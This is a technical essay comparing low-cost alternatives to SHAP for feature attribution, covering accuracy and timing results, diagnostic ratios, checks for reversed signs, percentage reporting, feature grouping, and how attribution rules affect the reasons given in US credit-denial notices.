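Kernel SHAP's large error is surprising. Lundberg and Lee introduced it as a way to match the accuracy of earlier sampling methods with fewer model evaluations. *Alternative Methods to SHAP Derived from Properties of Kernels* (Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino, 2024) shows that Kernel SHAP's weighted regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition.

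Eight features form only 256 coalitions, fewer than many programs sample by default. An error with so few features therefore suggests a very small sample or a different background dataset, rather than a weakness of the regression itself. Hiraki and colleagues mention the limited number of sampled coalitions as a possible cause but do not investigate it. Until someone does, ESENSC's large advantage over Kernel SHAP is weak evidence in its favour.

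TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values quickly, and its current version has two settings. The interventional setting uses the same game as the exact benchmark. The path-dependent setting uses a different game, in which a split on an absent feature follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that took it. Its distance from the benchmark is therefore not an approximation error, and a rule can be closer to the benchmark than path-dependent TreeSHAP without being a better way to compute Shapley values.

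Permutation SHAP is the most useful comparison because it starts from the same game and, like ESENSC, is exact when all interactions are between pairs. In the March version, it used (2n + 1) · 10 evaluations, enough for ten feature orders and their reverses. ESENSC reached similar accuracy with about a tenth as many evaluations, which is the strongest result in its favour.

### Running time

Exact SHAP's running time grew exponentially with the number of features, while that of the low-compute rules grew roughly in proportion to it, up to 512 features. The sampling methods were slower than the low-compute rules for both models. For XGBoost, TreeSHAP was faster than the sampling methods but slower than the low-compute rules.

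| Number of features | ESENSC | Permutation SHAP, as tested | Exact SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 170 | 256 |
| 16 | 34 | 330 | 65,536 |
| 512 | 1,026 | 10,250 | about 10^154 |

Most of the difference in time comes from the number of evaluations per prediction, which the table lists. ESENSC's advantage over Permutation SHAP depends on the chosen budget, because Permutation SHAP would need about as many evaluations as ESENSC if it used only a single order and its reverse. Hiraki and colleagues note that a smaller budget generally makes the sampling methods less accurate, but in the March version they do not report how much accuracy Permutation SHAP would lose at ESENSC's budget.

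The timing tests can go up to 512 features because they do not require exact SHAP values. The accuracy tests stop at 16, so they do not show that ESENSC is accurate with hundreds of features, where its speed would be most useful.

### Evidence from other studies

Independent support for ESENSC comes from work on Kernel SHAP. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) reports good results from the first "layer" of coalitions alone, which appears to mean those with one feature known or one withheld. ESENSC uses the same coalitions. The general formula in the 2024 paper by Hiraki, Ishihara and Shino shows how close the two methods are. If the regression gives equal weight to these two kinds of coalition and none to the others, each feature receives

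b_i + R / n,

where b_i is its boundary score and R is the residual. This is the average of the equal-surplus rule and ENSC, before the correction for null features.

An earlier low-cost rule also uses both ends of the game. Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-Based Attribution Methods*, proposed FESP, which gives feature i

w · [v(i) − v(∅)] + (1 − w) · [v(∅) − v(N without i)],

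with w chosen so that the attributions sum to D. Mixed signs can push w outside the range from 0 to 1. In the three-feature game with contributions of 4, −1 and −5, w is −1 and FESP gives (8, −5, −1), compared with Shapley values of (6, −1, −3). If we add an unused column, no value of w makes the attributions sum to D.

The 2024 paper was purely theoretical and left it to later experiments to measure how much such rules differ. A 2025 Japanese conference paper by the same three researchers, *カーネル関数に基づくSHAPとその代替的な手法の比較分析*, found clear differences between SHAP and several alternatives in numerical examples and in gold price data. These results show that the choice of rule matters, but they don't show which rule explains a model best.

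The removal-and-retraining test by Liu and colleagues judges a feature ranking by performance loss instead of by SHAP. Its score adds up the losses after each removal, giving each loss 0.8 times the weight of the previous one. A higher score means the ranking put the most useful features first.

| Data and model | Equal surplus | FESP | Exact Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, LightGBM | 0.352 | 0.424 | 0.532 |
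| Concrete strength, TabM | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.491 |
| Income, LightGBM | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Income, TabM | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.054 |

The equal-surplus rule scored below the exact Shapley value in all four cases. However, on the concrete data with LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, it took 0.7 seconds, while the exact Shapley value took almost 12 minutes. On a crime dataset with 121 features, which is too many for exact Shapley values, the equal-surplus rule scored 0.232 with TabM, a neural network for tabular data, compared with 0.159 for Kernel SHAP.

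We can conclude little about ESENSC from these results because it was not in the comparison. FESP uses the same coalitions, but in games that divide a model's performance, it can give most of the weight to what each feature achieves alone. For example, if the full model with 15 features has an R² of 0.9, removing any one feature makes no difference, and each feature alone reaches 0.15, then FESP's weight w on the features' performance alone is 0.91. ESENSC always gives equal weight to what a feature achieves alone and what the full model loses without it.

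### What the comparison leaves open

Using SHAP as the benchmark limits what the main comparison can show, because a rule that matched SHAP perfectly would share its faults. In the removal test of Liu and colleagues, for example, a graph-based approximation scored higher than the exact Shapley value on the concrete data with TabM, at 0.499 to 0.491.

The padded columns are also random noise, unlike most real features. A model trained on only 800 rows will probably fit some of that noise, and ESENSC then counts the columns as active. The padding could therefore have been a good test of how ESENSC treats nearly null features, but an average over all features does not show how much credit the random columns received.

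The results might also be different for a model of the whole state. California Housing lists neighbouring districts together, so the first 1,000 of its more than 20,000 rows are not a random sample. Latitude and longitude vary less among them, which could weaken interactions involving location.

The largest gap is that Hiraki and colleagues do not link the measured deviations to the predictions in which D and A have opposite signs. Order reversal, inflation and a few extreme predictions could each produce large average errors.

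### A test that would separate the causes

One could find out by sorting the predictions in two ways. The first is whether D and A have the same sign. The second is how much the stand-alone contributions cancel, which we can measure with

c = |A| / Σ|a_i|.

This ratio is 1 if all the non-zero contributions have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. The earlier games show that the two conditions can occur separately.

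| Game | Signs of D and A | c | Fault of the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions 6 and 2, D = 12 | same | 1 | none |
| Contributions 10 and −9, D = 15 | same | 0.05 | inflation |
| Contributions 4, −1 and −5, D = 2 | opposite | 0.20 | reversal |
| Logistic model, baseline 0.881 | opposite | 0.63 | reversal and shrinkage |

For each combination of sign agreement and c, the test results would include the number of predictions, the median error, the rank correlation with SHAP and the share of attributions with the wrong sign. Predictions where D or A is zero would need a separate group.

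If reversal is the main cause, the plain proportional rule should have a low rank correlation wherever the signs differ, even when c is large. If inflation is the main cause, the rule's errors should be concentrated at low values of c, whether or not the signs agree. When c is low, PARPA should then do worse than PAROP if the signs agree and much better if they differ. ESENSC's errors should depend less on either condition, because they come from interactions among three or more features.

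None of this needs new coalition values, since computing exact SHAP already produces all of them. Two hundred predictions may be too few, though. If the signs disagree in 5% of cases, there would be only ten such predictions. Using the eight original features of California Housing would allow a much larger sample with less computation. Exact SHAP for all of its roughly 20,600 districts would take about 5.3 million coalition values, fewer than half of the 13.1 million needed for 200 predictions with 16 features.

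## Checking an attribution and reporting it

To check the attribution for a single prediction, we start with the n + 2 coalition values: v(∅), v(N), and v(i) for each feature i. If we keep the model's output for every background row, not just the averages, most of the checks below need no further model runs.

### Two ratios

First compute D, A and Σ|a_i|, the sum of the absolute stand-alone contributions. Two ratios then describe the game:

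cancellation: c = |A| / Σ|a_i|

interaction: |r| = |D − A| / Σ|a_i|.

The ratio c, from the previous section, is low when the contributions mostly cancel, and r is the adjustment from the plus-minus rule. In the three-feature game, Σ|a_i| is 10, so c is 0.2 and |r| is 0.4.

Together the ratios give the factor by which the proportional rule multiplies every contribution:

D / A = 1 ± |r| / c,

with a plus sign if the interaction total has the same sign as A. In the three-feature game this is 1 − 2 = −1. D and A can therefore have opposite signs only if |r| is larger than c. If |r| is less than a tenth of c, the proportional rule changes each contribution by less than 10%.

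| Game | Cancellation | Interaction | D / A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions 6 and 2, D = 12 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Contributions 10 and −9, D = 15 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 15 |
| Contributions 4, −1 and −5, D = 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1 |
| Location and condition, D = 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Logistic model, probability | 0.63 | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Logistic model, log-odds | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |

As the last row shows, strong cancellation does no harm if the features do not interact. But |r| can be small even when features do interact, because the interactions can offset each other.

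The proportional rule is unusable when D and A have opposite signs, and when A is near zero, PARPA is unsafe as well. Rules that multiply by D, including ROP, PARPA and equal division, are unusable when D is near zero. If |r| is above 1, the plus-minus rule has a negative multiplier. Even a moderate |r| is a reason to avoid the equal-surplus rule, which gives (D − A) / n even to features that took no part in any interaction.

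Whether A counts as near zero depends on its standard error, which we can estimate from the background sample. A is the average of the values we would get against each background row alone, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of rows. With the two background rows used earlier, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the values are −2 and 7. Their average is 2.5 and the standard error is 4.5, so the sign of A is very uncertain. The same calculation works for D.

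### Adding a column with a known effect

One way to check an attribution method is to add a column that the model ignores and see whether it receives any attribution. This takes no further model runs, because adding the column to a coalition leaves the coalition's value unchanged. It is better than training a new model with a random column, since the new model may give that column some weight.

The proportional rule passes this test even when it reverses every other attribution. A stricter version adds a fixed amount, such as 3, to the value of every coalition that contains the new column. The column doesn't interact with any other feature, so it should receive exactly 3. Here are the results for the three-feature game.

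| Rule | Column with no effect | Column with an effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 0 | 15 |
| PARPA | 0.57 | 15 |
| Equal surplus | 1 | 4 |
| Plus-minus | 0 | 3.92 |
| ESENSC | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 3 |

If the effect were 2 instead of 3, A would be zero and the proportional rule would be undefined. ESENSC passes the test here but can fail it when three or more features interact, so the test is worth running on the actual game.

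### Comparing the order with both ends of the game

The next step is to compare the order of the attributions with the orders of the stand-alone contributions a_i and the removal contributions m_i. Computing the m_i requires n more coalition values. In the example, feature 1 exceeds feature 3 by 9 in both stand-alone contribution (4 against −5) and removal contribution (8 against −1), but the proportional rule attributes 9 less to feature 1 than to feature 3.

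With three features, the difference between two Shapley values is the average of these two differences, so nothing could justify that reversal. With more features, it also depends on how the two features compare when only some of the others are known. A reversed pair then suggests an error but doesn't prove one, and computing the values of a few medium-sized coalitions can settle the question.

If a_i and m_i rank a pair of features differently, as they did for the first two features of f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x2x3, either order may be right. The explanation should then mention the interaction, because a ranking alone will mislead some readers.

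Signs deserve the same comparison, which would expose the positive scores that PARPA and the equal-surplus rule give to feature 2.

### Changing the background and the scale

The stored outputs can be used to check whether the background sample is large enough, by splitting its rows into two halves and computing the attributions with each. If a feature's sign or the top of the ranking differs between the halves, the sample is too small to support the conclusion. Comparing two deliberately different backgrounds, such as all applicants and approved applicants, requires new runs and instead tests how the attributions depend on the choice of background.

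To check a classifier's attributions, one can convert the stored outputs to log-odds before averaging and repeat the calculation. In the logistic model, both proportional attributions change sign after the conversion, while the Shapley values keep theirs. If there is a single background row, a feature that always pushes the prediction one way must keep its sign, so a sign change is an error. If there are many background rows, a correct attribution for such a feature can change sign.

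### Choosing a rule

| Sign pattern | Coalition values | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with about 12 features or fewer | 2^n | Exact Shapley value | Needs no denominator, and 12 features take only 4,096 values |
| Any, with more features | Several times 2n | Permutation SHAP with reversed orders | Gives null features zero, and more orders reduce the error |
| Any, with a small residual R | 2n + 2 | ESENSC | Exact for pairwise interactions and unaffected by cancellation in A |
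| D and A agree, interaction below a tenth of cancellation | n + 2 | Proportional rule | Changes each contribution by less than 10% |
| Other patterns with interaction below 1 | n + 2 | Plus-minus | Keeps every sign, though nobody seems to have tested it on real models |
| Interaction of 1 or more, or no stand-alone effects | n + 2 | None | These values do not show which features interact, so compute the removal contributions |

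For tree models, TreeSHAP in its interventional setting can replace the first two rows.

For signs, "small" in the third row means that |R| / k is smaller than |b_i|, where k is the number of active features and b_i is the feature's boundary score. A feature that meets this condition keeps the sign of b_i. The fourth feature of f = 1.2x1x2x3 + 0.1x4, which received the wrong sign, does not meet it.

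A zero from ESENSC needs a separate check because the SHAP value may not be zero. Hiraki and colleagues prove that the two can differ only if the feature belongs to interactions of different sizes whose dividends cancel. Revealing the feature after a random half of the others are known, and repeating this a few times, will often expose the effect. In the triage model, a warning sign that looked inactive adds 9 points when exactly one other sign is known.

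### Percentages

A sound attribution can still be reported misleadingly, because software and analysts often convert scores to percentages. Dividing the Shapley values (6, −1, −3) by their sum gives 300%, −50% and −150%. This is proportional allocation again, with the same small denominator. In the house-price example where D is 1, location and condition would receive 3,550% and −3,450%.

Percentages of D also lose the direction of the effects. The values (−6, 1, 3), with a D of −2, produce the same three percentages as (6, −1, −3), with a D of 2, although every feature has the opposite effect. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids the inflation and gives 60%, 10% and 30%, but a reader can no longer tell that only the first feature raised the prediction in the case where D is 2.

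Percentages work better when most contributions have the same sign. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares declined credit card applicants with an accepted one. For one declined applicant, credit age accounts for 59.5% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. Even here, percentages are a poor way to compare applicants. Credit age contributes 1.93 for this applicant and 1.57 for another, about a fifth less, but its percentage drops from 59.5% to 26.5% because the second applicant's gap is almost twice as large.

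The safest summary keeps the original units and gives the increases and decreases separately. For the three-feature game, it would list a baseline of 0, an increase of 6, a decrease of 4, and a prediction of 2. Percentages within each direction are then harmless. For example, feature 3 accounts for 75% of the decrease and feature 2 for 25%.

### Grouping features whose effects cancel

In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that grouping the same contributions in different ways gives very different subtotals. They study admissions to Berkeley's graduate school in 1973, where the admission rate was 44.52% for men and 30.35% for women. Their method divides the gap of −14.17 percentage points among twelve numbers, namely the applicants and the admissions in each of six departments.

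| Grouping | Positive total | Negative total |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate numbers | +28.1 | −42.2 |
| Applicants and admissions | +14.5 | −28.7 |
| Six departments | +1.0 | −15.2 |

Department A admitted 82% of the women who applied and 62% of the men, but its score of −6.77 points, the largest share of the gap, makes it look as if it treated women worst. That score is the sum of +12.15 for applicants and −18.92 for admissions, and both reflect how few women applied there. A grouped score should therefore be reported with its positive and negative parts.

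Grouping features is useful when their contributions cancel because of the model's formula and not because of anything a reader cares about. For example, the two nearly identical sensors in the model f = 5x1 − 4x2 have contributions of 5 and −4, which make more sense as a single contribution of 1. Credit inquiries over the past 12 and 24 months are another natural group. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* warns that the ranking of those two may be an artifact of their high correlation.

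To compute a Shapley value for a group of features, one can add up the members' values or treat the group as a single player. The results agree if all interactions are between pairs of features, but not in general. For f = x1x2x3, the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 sum to 2/3, but the two features receive 1/2 when treated as one player. A report should therefore include which method was used. Treating groups as players saves a lot of computation, because six groups require only 64 coalition values, however many features they contain.

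Grouping features can also remove the sign disagreement. If features 1 and 3 of the three-feature game form one player, the stand-alone contributions are 3 and −1, and A equals D. The proportional rule, the equal-surplus rule and the Shapley value then all give (3, −1), but the reader no longer sees the +6 and −3 inside the group.

### Averages over many predictions

Contributions with opposite signs also cancel when averaged across predictions. In the lender's linear model, new accounts contributed +6, −3 and −3 for the three applicants, which averages to zero. Income contributed −4, −4 and +2, which averages to −2. By average absolute contribution, however, new accounts matter more than income (4 compared with 3.3).

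The average of the absolute values is the better measure of importance, but it doesn't show direction. A fuller summary is that new accounts raised one applicant's score by 6 and lowered two others' scores by 3 each. For a large dataset, the share of predictions with a positive attribution and the median attribution in each direction give the same information, and a few extreme cases can't dominate them.

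Averaging percentages is worse than averaging scores, because predictions near the baseline have very large percentages. A relative measure should add up the scores first and divide once. Hiraki and colleagues' normalised attribution distance does this by dividing the total error over all predictions by the total of |D|.

### Reasons for denying credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to give reasons when they deny credit, so a reversed attribution is a legal problem as well as a technical one. The notice must be specific and state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

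Suppose the three-feature model computes a risk score and the background is one approved applicant with a score of 0. Feature 1 is a recent missed payment, feature 2 is a higher income, and feature 3 is a longer repayment history. The lender declines anyone who scores above 1, and the applicant whose score is being explained has a 2.

| Rule | Missed payment | Income | Repayment history | Reasons on the notice |
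|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | −4 | 1 | 5 | Repayment history, income |
| PARPA | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | Missed payment, income |
| Equal surplus | 5.33 | 0.33 | −3.67 | Missed payment, income |
| Shapley value | 6 | −1 | −3 | Missed payment |

The proportional rule omits the only factor that raised the risk and lists the two that lowered it. The applicant would probably conclude that their repayment history was too short. Nothing on the notice would correct this, because the official interpretation of Regulation B does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

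*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that, under the same interpretation, the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored and must include every principal reason. The proportional rule would breach the second condition here. ENSC could breach the first, because it gave the unused postcode a positive score in the earlier lending example, which could put the postcode on a notice.

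According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the law does not require lenders to use any single method to select reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds that neither statute nor regulation defines a principal reason well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons but discourages listing more than four. Because the notice lists so few reasons, a false second reason can mislead as much as a false first one.

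### The rules in 2026

Lenders must still state principal reasons, but in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars that gave guidance on this duty. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that complex algorithms do not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. The second was a related circular from 2023. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB called the withdrawals "not necessarily final". The withdrawals did not change Regulation B or its official interpretation, which contain the requirements.

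In April 2026 the CFPB published a broad revision of Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The core changes listed in The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the statement of reasons. A lawsuit against the revision was still pending in August, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

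Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a trade column, that the CFPB issued a new circular on algorithmic denials in May 2026. A lender should find the circular itself before relying on the column.

### How the comparison group changes the reason

Even correct Shapley values can support different reasons for a denial, depending on the background, meaning the applicants used for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* measured this on simulated denials. When it compared each declined applicant with passing applicants from a set band of scores, delinquency was the leading reason for 57% of declined applicants and revolving credit for 26%. It then narrowed the comparison to those in the band whom the model's trees treated most like the declined applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of declined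 applicants, and the median rank correlation between the two sets of attribution scores was 0.67.

In one case, selected because the change was large, revolving credit contributed −0.07 when the applicant was compared with the closer group, so it no longer counted as a reason. But the simulation's known probabilities showed that both revolving credit and delinquency were evidence against the applicant. The comparison missed the evidence from revolving credit because members of the closer group also used much of their available credit.

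These results concern the comparison group, not the rule that divides the gap. There seems to be no similar count of how often a different rule would change the stated reason. The HELOC experiments by Hiraki and colleagues do not provide one, because their models predicted a credit bureau's risk score rather than whether a lender denied the application.

For a denial, approved applicants are the natural comparison group, and they simplify the sign check. If they all scored below the cutoff, D must be positive for every declined applicant, as long as the explanation uses the same scale as the cutoff. The proportional rule then reverses the reasons exactly when A is negative. A lender should choose the comparison group before looking at individual results and record it with the output scale, the rule and the two ratios. Otherwise someone could try several groups and report whichever gives the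 most harmless-looking reason.
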